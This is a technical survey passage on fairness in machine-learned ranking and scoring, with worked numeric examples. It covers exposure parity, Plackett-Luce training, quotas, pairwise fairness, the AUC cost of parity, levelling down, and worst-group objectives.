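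For the six applicants, the program gives the best man and the best woman an equal chance of first or second place. The next man and woman share places three and four in the same way, and the last two share five and six. One way to do this is to use each of two lists half the time. The first list runs man, woman, woman, man, woman, man, and the second swaps the sexes. Average exposure is then 0.55 for both groups, and DCG falls 0.4%, from 2.647 to 2.636.

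Sorting by a score can also produce this solution. With a Lagrange multiplier on the exposure gap, as in classification, the best list sorts people by relevance plus a constant for their group. A bonus of 0.03 for women makes the best man and the best woman tie at 0.82, the next two at 0.81 and the last two at 0.80. Men get more exposure if every tie is broken in their favour, and women get more if the ties go to them, so a mixture of the two lists achieves parity.

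Parity holds only on average, however. In the list that starts with a man, the men's exposure is 0.60 and the women's is 0.51. Any single list has a gap of at least 0.06, because the first position gets so much attention. The same matrix can also be split into two lists that alternate men and women, each with a gap of 0.16 instead of 0.09. The linear program contains only the probabilities of positions, which are the same for both mixtures. Singh and Joachims also suggest fixing the random draw for each user, so that a repeated search returns the same list, but an employer who searches every week would then always see the same sex favoured.

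### What share of exposure is fair

The equal-exposure constraint does not depend on relevance. If the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the program would return the same mixture, and DCG would fall by 21%. Singh and Joachims therefore propose a constraint that makes each group's average exposure proportional to its average relevance. The table compares the two constraints for the original six applicants.

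| Requirement | Men's exposure | Women's exposure | DCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.710 | 0.391 | 2.647 |
| Proportional to relevance | 0.561 | 0.540 | 2.637 |
| Equal | 0.551 | 0.551 | 2.636 |

A further variant requires clicks to be proportional to relevance, where an item's click rate is its exposure times its relevance. When relevance barely varies within a group, the group's click rate divided by its relevance is roughly its exposure, so the constraint requires almost exactly equal exposure for these applicants.

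Making exposure proportional to relevance can be impossible. With three men and three women, the men's average exposure is at most 1.82 times the women's, which happens when all the men are ranked on top. If the men's average relevance were 0.8 and the women's 0.4, the required ratio would be 2, which no ranking could reach. Adding items that belong to neither group widens the range of possible ratios. Narasimhan and colleagues encountered this limit on their expert-search data.

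Exposure is an estimate that assumes attention depends only on position, but an eye-catching result may draw attention away from its neighbours. Heuss and Sarvi (2022), in *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*, treat the exposure in rankings with such interactions as impossible to estimate reliably. Their method chooses mixtures of rankings that mostly avoid showing these, without losing usefulness or fairness compared with earlier methods.

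Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Exposure* that providers care about income, and that the same exposure can earn different amounts. Suppose two equally relevant restaurants each get an exposure of 0.6, one at lunchtime, when a unit of exposure earns 1, and the other in mid-afternoon, when it earns 0.2. Their incomes are 0.60 and 0.12. Li and colleagues therefore require cumulative income, exposure times income per unit of exposure, to be proportional to relevance. Most ranking systems may not have the data needed for this, and the income curves in the paper's own tests are partly synthetic, fitted to advertising and e-commerce logs.

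### Learning a random ranking

The linear program assumes that every item's relevance is already known. Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, instead trained a model that turns the items' features directly into a random ranking. They used the Plackett-Luce model, which fills the list from the top, drawing each item from those remaining with probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

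For example, suppose the exponentials of three items' scores are 6, 3 and 1. The first item takes first place with probability 60%. If it does, the second item takes second place with probability 75%, so the list in order of score appears 45% of the time. The three items' exposures are 0.84, 0.71 and 0.58. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each score and sorting gives the same distribution over lists, so a Plackett-Luce model is a randomized score.

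The training objective is expected NDCG minus $\lambda$ times a measure of unfair exposure. A developer picks $\lambda$, trains the model and only then learns how much unfairness remains. The average over all possible lists has too many terms to compute, so the method uses a policy gradient:

1. The model scores the items for a query, and the program draws a sample of lists.
2. It computes the NDCG of each list and subtracts the average.
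3. It changes the model to make better-than-average lists more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely.
4. It treats unfairness, which also depends on averages over the drawn lists, in the same way.

The unfairness measure is one-sided. With merit $M$ as some function of relevance, and group $i$ the one with more merit, it is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{\mathrm{exposure}_i}{M_i}-\frac{\mathrm{exposure}_j}{M_j}\right).$$

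For the six applicants sorted by relevance, this difference is 0.71/0.81 − 0.39/0.78 = 0.38. Only excess exposure for the group with more merit counts, so a group with little merit may get more than its share, as happens whenever a list has places left over for barely relevant items. This removes the infeasible cases of the linear program. Singh and Joachims also found that training could avoid features that are biased against a group, which a program that only re-orders finished scores cannot detect.

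Sampling makes the gradient noisy and slow to compute. Oosterhuis's PL-Rank algorithm, from *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (2021), computes it much faster by using the structure of the Plackett-Luce model. But in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026), Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues trained with PL-Rank on MSLR-Web30k, a set of 30,000 search queries with about 125 documents each, and its performance started to collapse within 250 passes over the data. They attribute this to rounding errors, since they used 32-bit numbers and the original experiments used 64-bit ones.

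Their replacement estimates each document's expected exposure and treats any fairness or relevance goal as an ordinary function of those exposures. To reduce noise, it uses each remaining document's probability of coming next at every position, instead of only recording where each sampled list placed each document. In the example above, one sampled list that starts with the first item contributes 30% and 10% of the attention at the top to the others' estimates.

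With 100 sampled lists per query, this method reached an NDCG@10 of 0.4815 on MSLR-Web30k, against 0.4788 for the best alternative. On fairness losses, which here compare individual documents instead of groups, it did no better than a simpler estimator. However, these results come from an incorrect formula, which left out the case where a document isn't placed in the top ten. Oosterhuis and colleagues published a correction but did not have time to rerun the experiments, so 0.4815 is not the corrected method's score. PL-Rank's collapse doesn't depend on this error.

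Other recent work keeps a target for the constraint and adjusts its multiplier during training. As in the constrained methods for AUC, noise in each batch makes the multiplier fluctuate. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits the multiplier into a stored value $u$ and a pressure $\max(0,u+\rho c)$, where $c$ is the batch's estimate of the violation and $\rho$ is a scale. The model trains against the pressure, while the stored value moves only part of the way towards it. Suppose $u=0.5$, $\rho=2$ and the stored value moves a tenth of the way. A violation of 0.1 gives a pressure of 0.7 and a new stored value of 0.52. If the next batch satisfies the constraint with room to spare, at $c=-0.4$, the pressure drops to zero but the stored value falls only to 0.47.

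Liu and colleagues tested this on tasks that included a neural ranker with exposure constraints. Across the tasks, it produced smaller violations and steadier multipliers than standard updates did, with similar performance on the main objective. Their convergence proof requires a convex problem with linear constraints, so it doesn't cover a neural ranker.

### Quotas for the top positions

Quotas on the top $k$ positions are simpler than constraints on exposure. For each group, a developer sets a lower and an upper limit on how many of its members may appear there. If at least two women must be among the top four of the six applicants, the best list is man, man, woman, woman. It satisfies the quota, but the two men get an average exposure of 0.82 and the two women 0.47, because the quota doesn't constrain the order within the top four.

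A stricter rule sets a quota for every prefix of the list (the top one, the top two and so on). *Fairness in Ranking* notes that such tests are pass or fail, so a list that fails at any prefix counts as unfair, whereas exposure measures how unfair a list is.

Quotas have an advantage over expected exposure because a single list can satisfy them. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) argues that a short list has too few places to share exposure fairly, so researchers usually average over many lists. It adds that every list may have to be fair when the lists show job candidates to recruiters.

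A Plackett-Luce model with fair average exposure can easily draw a list that breaks a quota. *Optimizing Group-Fair Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Ex-Post Fairness* (2023) therefore restricts the model to lists that meet the quota. The model first draws a pattern of groups that meets it, such as man, woman, woman, man, and then fills each group's places by Plackett-Luce draws within that group. Training maximises expected relevance over these lists alone.

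### Pairwise fairness in a live recommender

Constraints on group exposure require a group label for each item, and the proportional ones also require its relevance. Large recommenders often lack both. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied a Google system that retrieves relevant items, then ranks them with a neural network by predicted clicks and later engagement. The group of interest made up about 0.2% of items, and Google knew the group of only a small percentage of items, so it could not adjust scores by group while the system was running.

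Clicks are poor evidence of what users prefer, because people click on what the system puts at the top. For a small share of queries, Beutel and colleagues took two random items from the retrieved set and showed them in positions two and three in random order. A click on one of them is then unbiased evidence of which item users prefer. From these pairs they estimated the chance that the model ranks the clicked item above the other, within groups and across groups, as in the matrix of pair accuracies. They compared only clicks that led to similar engagement, so that a model couldn't score well by ranking clickbait highly.

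Beutel and colleagues used half of these pairs to train the model with an added penalty. The penalty is the absolute correlation, over cross-group pairs, between the clicked item's score margin over the other item and the clicked item's group. It is zero when the average margin is the same for both groups, which does not guarantee equal accuracy. If one group's margins are 0.5 and −0.3 and the other's are 0.1 and 0.1, both average 0.1, but the model ordered half of the first group's pairs correctly and all of the second's. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty has no guarantee and chose it because it worked well and was easy to use.

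They tested on the other half of the pairs. For confidentiality, they published only ratios, so the table shows how much higher accuracy was for other items than for the group's items.

| Pairs | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Across groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| Within groups | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| All | 8.3% | 2.5% |

The figure for all pairs is lower than the other two because the group is so small that its items almost always compete with outsiders, while outsiders almost always compete with each other. The 8.3% therefore compares the model's accuracy on two different tasks, and most of the problem did not show up in it.

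The gap closed partly because the model became less accurate for other items in cross-group pairs. Engagement stayed level in most live experiments, which is unsurprising when the group makes up one in 500 items. Before the change, the model ranked the group's items above others about as often as users preferred them. Afterwards, it ranked them above others noticeably more often than users preferred them, so closing the gap conflicted with calibration, as it does for risk scores.

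Equal pair accuracy also doesn't guarantee equal exposure. Beutel and colleagues proved that it gives clicked items the same average position in both groups. But if one group's clicked items are always third and the other's alternate between first and fifth, both average third place, while their average exposures are 0.50 and 0.69. Pair accuracy also doesn't measure the retrieval stage, because an item that stage never returns appears in no pair.

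### What sorting by a score cannot do

Most of these systems give each item a score and sort by it. This is optimal for relevance alone, since DCG is a sum with one term per item. Singh and Kash showed in June 2026 that sorting by score can fail when fairness matters as well. They measure unfairness on each list as the absolute difference between the groups' averages of attention times relevance, and they maximize $\alpha$ times utility minus $(1-\alpha)$ times unfairness. They let the score depend on the item's true relevance and group, to rule out a shortage of data as the cause of the failure.

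Their counterexample has two types of item, one from group a and one from group b, both with relevance 1. Every order then has the same DCG, so only fairness matters. A deterministic score must put either all the a's first or all the b's first.

The example uses lists of three items, with attention weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.50 for the first, second and third positions. Some lists have one item from group a and two from group b, and others have two from a and one from b. The table gives the unfairness of each ranking rule.

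| Rule | One a, two b's | Two a's, one b |
|---|---|---|
| Score that puts a first | 0.435 | 0.315 |
| Score that puts b first | 0.315 | 0.435 |
| Best randomized score | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| Best order for each list | 0.119 | 0.119 |

The best order puts the odd one out in the middle. A fixed score can't do this, because it gives identical items the same score, and the order b, a, b needs one b above the a and an identical b below it. Random scores help a little. If the two kinds of list are equally common, no way of drawing scores independently at random works better than using the same distribution for both groups. This shuffles the list, which puts the odd one out in the middle only a third of the time.

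Singh and Kash proved that such cases exist for every $\alpha$ below 1 and for almost any attention curve. The exceptions are curves, such as a straight line, where every pair of positions equally far from the top and bottom has the same total weight. The loss is largest when fairness has most of the weight and the groups are about equally relevant. If one group is much more relevant, relevance determines the order and the loss disappears.

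The result depends on measuring the gap in exposure on each list separately and averaging the absolute values. If unfairness were the gap in *expected* exposure, the shuffle would have none, because lists that favour a would cancel out lists that favour b, and a group bonus with random tie-breaking would solve the linear program, as the job-applicant example showed. For a recruiter who sees one list, the gap on that list is the one that matters, but for a streaming service the total over millions of lists is probably more relevant.

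A total gap over many queries is linear in the rankings, so a penalty on it again becomes an adjustment to each item's relevance. Drawing one of two such adjusted scores at random for each query is enough to reach the optimum. Singh and Kash argue that scoring is suboptimal here too, but their comparison allows only one deterministic score. In their test, the best single score with no gap had a utility of 11.75, against 13.21 for direct optimisation. These figures are approximate, since the supposedly optimal program does slightly worse than the best score at $\alpha=0.8$ and $0.9$.

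### Building the list one place at a time

The alternative is to predict relevance first and then construct each list while accounting for fairness. Exhaustive search tries every order, which is possible for eight items (at most 40,320 orders) but not for much longer lists. Singh and Kash tested two shortcuts.

Greedy search fills the list from the top. At each place it considers only the most relevant remaining item of each group and picks the one that gives the better trade-off so far. In a list with one a and two b's, starting with a gives a gap of 1 and starting with b gives 0.5, so b goes first. Adding a next reduces the gap to 0.13, while adding the other b would raise it to 0.82. The resulting list, b, a, b, is optimal. But greedy search can commit early to a choice that turns out badly. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial lists, four in the main experiment, and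 dropping the worst after each step.

On synthetic data with five types of document and eight documents per query, the best deterministic score and a trained Plackett-Luce model had nearly the same trade-off curve. Exhaustive search did clearly better than both. Greedy search came close to exhaustive search when utility had more than half the weight, and beam search stayed close over a wider range of weights. Every method used the true relevance, so the gap between the two scoring methods and exhaustive search is due to scoring itself.

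The experiments on real data are weaker evidence. On COMPAS, with ten defendants per list, greedy and beam search beat the Plackett-Luce model over most of the range. But they used relevance predicted by boosted trees, while the Plackett-Luce model was linear, so part of their advantage may come from the better predictor. The results on MovieLens film ratings are consistent with this, since greedy and beam search did about as well as Plackett-Luce when a linear model predicted relevance and better only with boosted trees. On German credit records, both searches beat two Plackett-Luce methods, although greedy search did better than beam search when fairness had most of the weight.

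The theorems do not cover fairness rules that apply to the scores themselves, such as a requirement that scores reveal little about group membership. Singh and Kash think sorting may well be optimal for those. The theorems also assume that an item's score depends on that item alone. A neural ranker that takes the whole list as input could score the same document high in one list and low in another, and the counterexample doesn't rule out such a model finding the best order.

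## What parity costs in AUC and who bears the cost

Most of the fairness methods covered so far reduced the gap between groups but made the model slightly worse. The claim that fairness reduces accuracy is a theorem in one narrow sense. A fairness constraint only removes scoring functions from the set a developer could use, so the best function left cannot have a higher AUC than the best one in the full set.

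The theorem compares two optima, for the same objective, on the same data distribution and over the same set of models. A comparison of two trained models can come out differently for several reasons:

- The original model may not be optimal on new data. On the small expert-search data set of Narasimhan and colleagues, the constraint raised test AUC slightly, probably by reducing overfitting.
- The best model may already satisfy the constraint, which then costs nothing.
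- The training method may lose more than the constraint requires. Narasimhan and colleagues lost 17 points of AUC on one problem where another method lost three for the same largest gap. Sorting by a score can also rule out the best fair ranked list.
- The recorded labels may be wrong, so that a lower AUC on them doesn't mean a worse ranking of people.

Adding a simple fairness penalty to the loss can produce a model that is not Pareto-efficient, meaning that another model would do better for one group without doing worse for any other. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) shows this on three classification tasks.

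### Two groups with normal scores

When the model may use the group, an exact formula gives the increase in squared loss due to parity. For AUC, an example shows what determines the reduction. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 2 for group a's positives, 1 for group b's positives and 0 for all negatives. Group a has two thirds of the positives, and group b has two thirds of the negatives.

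The difference between two independent scores has standard deviation $\sqrt2$. If a developer adds $s$ to every score in b, the cross-group AUCs are therefore

$$A_{ab}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{2-s}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad A_{ba}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+s}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The within-group AUCs stay at 0.921 in a and 0.760 in b. Pairs of a positive from a and a negative from b make up 4/9 of all pairs, the opposite kind makes up 1/9, and each within-group kind makes up 2/9.

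| Shift added to b | a's positives over b's negatives | b's positives over a's negatives | Gap | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.42 (highest AUC) | 0.957 | 0.658 | 0.299 | 0.872 |
| 0 | 0.921 | 0.760 | 0.161 | 0.868 |
| 0.5 (parity) | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0 | 0.849 |

Parity lowers AUC by 2.3 points compared with the best shift. Closing the first 46% of the gap accounts for only 0.4 points of that loss, and closing the rest accounts for 1.9.

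With 30 positives and 30 negatives there are 900 pairs. Moving from the best shift to parity puts about 40 more of the 400 pairs with a positive from a and a negative from b in the wrong order, and corrects about 20 of the 100 pairs with a positive from b and a negative from a. The overall AUC falls because there are four times as many pairs of the first kind. The chance that a positive in a outscores a random negative falls from 94.5% to 87.8%, while for a positive in b it rises from 72.6% to 79.2%.

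The best shift is $s=0.5-\tfrac23\ln r$, where $r$ is the number of pairs of the first cross-group kind for each pair of the other kind. Here $r=4$. When the groups have the same base rate, the two kinds are equally common, so $\ln r=0$ and the best shift is 0.5, which is exactly parity. For example, if half the positives and half the negatives are in each group, the unshifted scores have an AUC of 0.841 and parity raises it to 0.848. The AUC lost by choosing parity over the best shift therefore comes from the difference in base rates.

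Shifting the scores loses more AUC than parity requires. Ranking everyone by their true odds of being positive gives an AUC of 0.877, and adding a constant to group b's log-odds until the cross-group AUCs are equal lowers it to 0.856. A developer who compared the unshifted scores (0.868) with the shifted ones (0.849) would conclude that parity lowers AUC by 1.9 points, but the better fair score is only 1.2 points below the unshifted scores.

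### Who paid in a toxicity classifier

Real training can move errors between groups in a similar way. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained three versions of DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 online comments. The first minimised the average loss, the second gave more weight to comments with rare combinations of identity and label, and the third used Group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of whichever groups have the highest loss.

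On 20,000 test comments, both fairness methods raised BPSN AUC for all eight identities, so harmless comments that mention an identity outscored toxic background comments less often. Both also lowered BNSP AUC for every identity with enough toxic comments to measure it, so toxic comments that mention the identity scored below harmless background comments more often.

| Identity | Standard: BPSN | BNSP | Reweighted: BPSN | BNSP | Group DRO: BPSN | BNSP |
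|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.780 | 0.948 | 0.884 | 0.830 | 0.866 | 0.855 |
| Christian | 0.912 | 0.951 | 0.972 | 0.831 | 0.938 | 0.903 |
| Female | 0.880 | 0.954 | 0.940 | 0.852 | 0.892 | 0.926 |
| Male | 0.865 | 0.964 | 0.925 | 0.857 | 0.885 | 0.914 |

Overall AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.926 with reweighting and to 0.928 with Group DRO. AUC within each identity barely changed, so the methods mostly moved the scores of comments that mention an identity relative to the rest, as the shift does in the example. People who write harmless comments about an identity gain from this. People targeted by toxic comments about that identity are worse off, because a moderator would catch fewer of those comments. Both may well belong to the same group.

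Neither method was designed for parity, and reweighting overshot it. For comments that mention Christians, reweighting moved BPSN from 0.04 below BNSP to 0.14 above it. Group DRO brought the two within 0.035 of each other for all four identities, with a slightly higher overall AUC.

The calibration results don't show that either method is better. Surana measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average difference between the predicted and actual share of toxic comments across 15 bins of predictions.

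| Training | ECE, all comments | ECE, background | Extra ECE for the eight identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.029 to 0.134 |
| Reweighted | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.049 to 0.232 |
| Group DRO | 0.134 | 0.118 | −0.014 to 0.027 |

Reweighting made calibration worse for every identity. Group DRO left no significant differences between the identities and the background, but only because its probabilities were badly off for all of them. (The paper's abstract gives Group DRO's overall figure as 0.118, which is the background figure.) The extra error for small groups is partly an artefact, because expected calibration error (ECE) is never negative and, in a group of 83 comments, chance alone moves the share of toxic comments in each bin away from the prediction.

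Better ranking also didn't make decisions more equal. At a threshold of 0.5, the error rate on comments that mention white people was 20 points above the background rate with standard training, 22 points with reweighting and 21 with Group DRO. In the three identity groups that Surana checked, reweighting and Group DRO also gave 1.5% to 4.3% of harmless comments a toxicity probability above 0.99, while the standard model gave none such a high score. A platform that automatically deletes comments scored above 0.99 would therefore delete harmless ones that the standard model would have left up. The study's intervals come from resampling the test comments, so they don't cover the variation between training runs.

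### Levelling down

The shift to parity helped someone, but a fairness method can also level down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. In the example with normal scores, a developer who wanted equal within-group AUCs could add random noise with standard deviation 1.73 to every score in a. Both groups would then have an AUC of 0.760, but the ranking within b would be no better than before. The chance that b's positives outscore a's negatives would fall from 0.760 to 0.673, and the overall AUC would drop from 0.868 to 0.775.

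*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many fairness measures encourage this result because they record only how performance is distributed between groups, not how good it is. It calls this approach "strict egalitarianism by default" and proposes judging fairness by the harm to people instead. Medical imaging is an obvious place to test the objection, since a missed tumour is just as harmful when the model also misses tumours in other groups.

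In the extreme case, a model achieves parity by performing equally poorly for everyone. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning models that write chest X-ray reports, found that several existing models had small gaps between demographic groups but wrote much worse reports than the best ones, so a developer who chose by the gap alone would have picked a weak model.

Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found a less extreme case. They trained ordinary and simulated quantum classifiers on skin lesions and chest X-rays, and tried three fairness methods on each. On the skin data, the smallest gap in AUC between skin types was 0.011, down from 0.159, and that model's overall AUC fell from 0.737 to 0.695. They computed AUC by skin type only for the models without a fairness method, so we can't tell for certain which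 group lost. But the lightest-skinned patients had an AUC of 0.840 before, and the overall AUC of 0.695 with nearly equal groups suggests that theirs fell a lot.

Franco and colleagues accepted a method only if it reduced the gap and lowered overall AUC by no more than 0.02. Of 24 combinations of data, model and method, 14 passed, and seven of those raised AUC. The best one on the skin data cut the gap from 0.229 to 0.083 and raised AUC from 0.793 to 0.808. These changes in AUC are small, however. They chose the 0.02 margin to be at least as large as the variation between training runs, but the standard deviations in their tables are 0.03 to 0.05. Even the loss of 0.042 is within that range.

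The choice of graph can hide levelling down too. *FairPOT* and many other papers plot AUC against the gap between groups and call a model efficient if no other model is better on both axes. By that test, Franco and colleagues' model with the 0.011 gap is efficient, because no other model on the skin data had a smaller gap. On a graph with one axis for each group's AUC, making a group worse off would not count in the model's favour.

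Whether methods differ significantly can also depend on whether they are compared by the spread of AUC between subgroups or by the AUC of the worst-served subgroup. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies on 15 findings. The spread did not differ significantly among them (p = 0.32), but the AUC of the worst-served subgroup did, and one strategy ranked clearly last.

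Equalized odds can level down because each group's ROC curve limits the pairs of true and false positive rates it can reach, so the common pair must be one that the group the model ranks worst can reach. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured the effect on four prediction tasks from US census surveys. Enforcing equalized odds with separate thresholds lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both for the population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. Balanced accuracy, which counts both labels equally, fell by 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively.

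When these thresholds narrowed a gap by race or sex, accuracy stayed within one point of the original in only 1.7% of cases, so a cautious auditor would rarely choose such a model. Tomar's result is a warning that an unfiltered search can report these models as improvements in fairness.

Levelling down isn't universal. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight fairness methods on 44 tasks with tabular data, including income, credit and reoffending. The methods mostly moved favourable decisions from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged group. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose with a large effect size in 22% to 88% of the tasks, and the advantaged group's fell with a large effect size in 25% to 63%. Earlier studies of images and text had found levelling down. Part of the difference may come from the measures used,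 because a looser threshold raises a group's true positive rate even when it makes decisions about that group less accurate.

### Raising the worst-off group instead

If lowering the AUC of the best-served group does no good, a developer can aim to raise that of the worst-served one. In the example with normal scores, the lowest of the four AUCs at parity is the one within group b, 0.760. No shift can change it, and any shift between 0 and 1 keeps both cross-group AUCs at least that high. A developer who maximises the lowest AUC and breaks ties by overall AUC would therefore leave the scores unshifted, with an overall AUC of 0.868, which is 0.004 below the maximum.

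The argument for the worst-case rule is that parity lowers AUC by another 1.9 points without raising the minimum. A positive in b could reply that parity would raise their chance of outscoring a negative in a from 0.760 to 0.856, and that the worst-case rule ignores this gain because another comparison is just as bad. The rule leaves a cross-group gap of 0.161. Whether that gap matters depends on whether people in b have a claim to be treated as well as people in a, or only as well as possible.

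A related rule sets a floor on each group's recall (true positive rate). Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, argue that minimum recall, the lowest recall of any group, suits medicine better than equal recall. When a disease is rare, a model can equalise recall by calling everybody healthy, which a floor of 70% rules out. But calling everybody sick would satisfy the floor, so the developer also has to maximise accuracy.

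Floors are expensive to guarantee for small groups. If the recall on new data must exceed $k$ with a chosen probability, the recall on the validation data should exceed

$$k+z\sqrt{k(1-k)\Big(\frac1m+\frac1n\Big)},$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of sick patients from the group in the validation and test data, and $z$ is 1.645 for 95%. With 100 patients in each, a floor of 70% requires 81% in validation.

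Lowering a group's threshold can meet a floor without retraining, but it wrongly flags more healthy people in that group. In the example, a threshold of 1 catches 84% of a's positives and 50% of b's, and wrongly flags 16% of the negatives in each group. Lowering b's threshold to 0 catches 84% of b's positives but flags 50% of b's negatives. Raising a's threshold to 2 would also equalise the true positive rates, at 50%, but would miss more disease in a.

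*Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* recommends the lower threshold only if subgroup analysis first shows that the model underdiagnoses the group. The follow-up should also carry little risk and offer a large benefit, and a person should review cases before the next step. In bowel cancer screening, for example, a specialist nurse checks whether a patient is fit for a colonoscopy.

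Training that concentrates on the worst group can reduce overall AUC only slightly. Kurian and colleagues trained on 3,300 eye scans to detect glaucoma, and reduced the average disparity across age, race and sex from 0.354 to 0.226 while losing 0.006 of AUC. Group DRO reduced the disparity to 0.323 and lost 0.011, and the method with the second-smallest disparity (0.252) lost 0.061. The study's disparity measure is a ratio, however, so it improves whether the lowest group rate rises or the highest falls.

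There are several objections to worst-group goals:

- The worst group may be a matter of chance. When Tomar trained the same kind of model twice with different random seeds, the worst-off combination of race and sex changed in 58% of the flagged cases.
- The group may be hard to predict because its labels are noisy or its features say little. Extra weight then lowers accuracy for others and helps nobody.
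- A single minimum ignores everyone above it. Without a rule for ties, an AUC of 0.856 in the cross-group comparisons counts for no more than 0.760.
- Training that keeps raising weights can ruin the probabilities, as Group DRO did in the toxicity study.

A stricter rule avoids part of the problem by requiring that no group do worse than it did with ordinary training. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, applied it to seven image data sets, including two of skin lesions. They carefully tuned ordinary training and chose the model closest to an ideal point at which every group has its best observed accuracy. They then looked for models that improved on this baseline for both groups, and accepted a compromise between the groups only if they found none.

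Most of the specialised fairness methods did not reliably beat the tuned baseline. A composite data augmentation method, which trains on altered copies of the images, consistently narrowed gaps without losing accuracy. The optimiser and its learning rate also strongly affected both accuracy and fairness. If a study's baseline is poorly tuned, a fairness method can therefore appear to improve fairness without losing accuracy when it mainly compensates for the poor tuning.

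### When accuracy and fairness rise together

Property tax is the clearest case of joint improvement. US counties estimate what each home is worth and tax owners in proportion. Assessors tend to set values too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay a higher rate. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, using 26 million sales from 95% of US counties.

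They first trained a simple model on three property characteristics in each of 2,059 counties, then added as many others as the data offered. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907. In a second experiment, they added neighbourhood data from the Census Bureau to the counties' existing assessments. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229. In both experiments, at least one measure did not change significantly in the remaining counties, so the high rates of improvement do not mean that extra data helps everywhere.

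The main reason is how the study measures fairness. One of its measures is the slope when the logarithm of the ratio of assessed value to sale price is regressed on the logarithm of the sale price. A slope of zero is a proportional tax, and a negative slope means that expensive homes get lower ratios. Let $y$ be the log sale price and $\hat y$ the log assessment. The slope is

$$\beta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y-y,\,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}-1.$$

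If $\hat y$ is the best prediction from the available features, the covariance of $\hat y$ and $y$ equals the variance of $\hat y$, and $\beta$ equals $R^2-1$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in log prices that the model explains. The unfairness then equals the share the model doesn't explain. With an $R^2$ of 0.6, a home that sells for twice as much as another has, on average, a ratio 24% lower. With an $R^2$ of 0.8, the difference is 13%. An assessor who knows little about a home predicts a price near the county average, which overtaxes cheap homes, while more information spreads the predictions out.

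The link can fail when assessments aren't best predictions. Smith and colleagues give the example of appeals in Cook County, Illinois, where owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals usually correct values that were too high, so they make assessments more accurate on average but also make the tax more regressive.

These results don't contradict the theorem, because Smith and colleagues imposed no parity constraint and changed the information available to the model, which enlarges the set of possible predictions. They acknowledge that trade-offs may reappear once counties come close to the best possible assessments. They measure accuracy by treating the sale price as the true value, although other research has found that homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods are appraised at as much as 23% less than comparable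 homes elsewhere.

Better information can have a similar effect on other kinds of model. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) added patient records from other sources to intensive care models and found no considerable trade-off between overall and subgroup accuracy. A cross-group gap in AUC also tends to shrink as a calibrated score becomes more informative.

In the example with normal scores, suppose new features raise the scores of b's positives from N(1,1) to N(2,1), so that the model predicts equally well in both groups. All four AUCs are then 0.921 without any shift, compared with 0.849 for the old scores at parity. A developer who cared only about AUC could still reach 0.933 by subtracting 0.69 from b's scores, because the base rates still differ. Parity therefore lowers AUC by 1.1 points, compared with 2.3 for the old scores.
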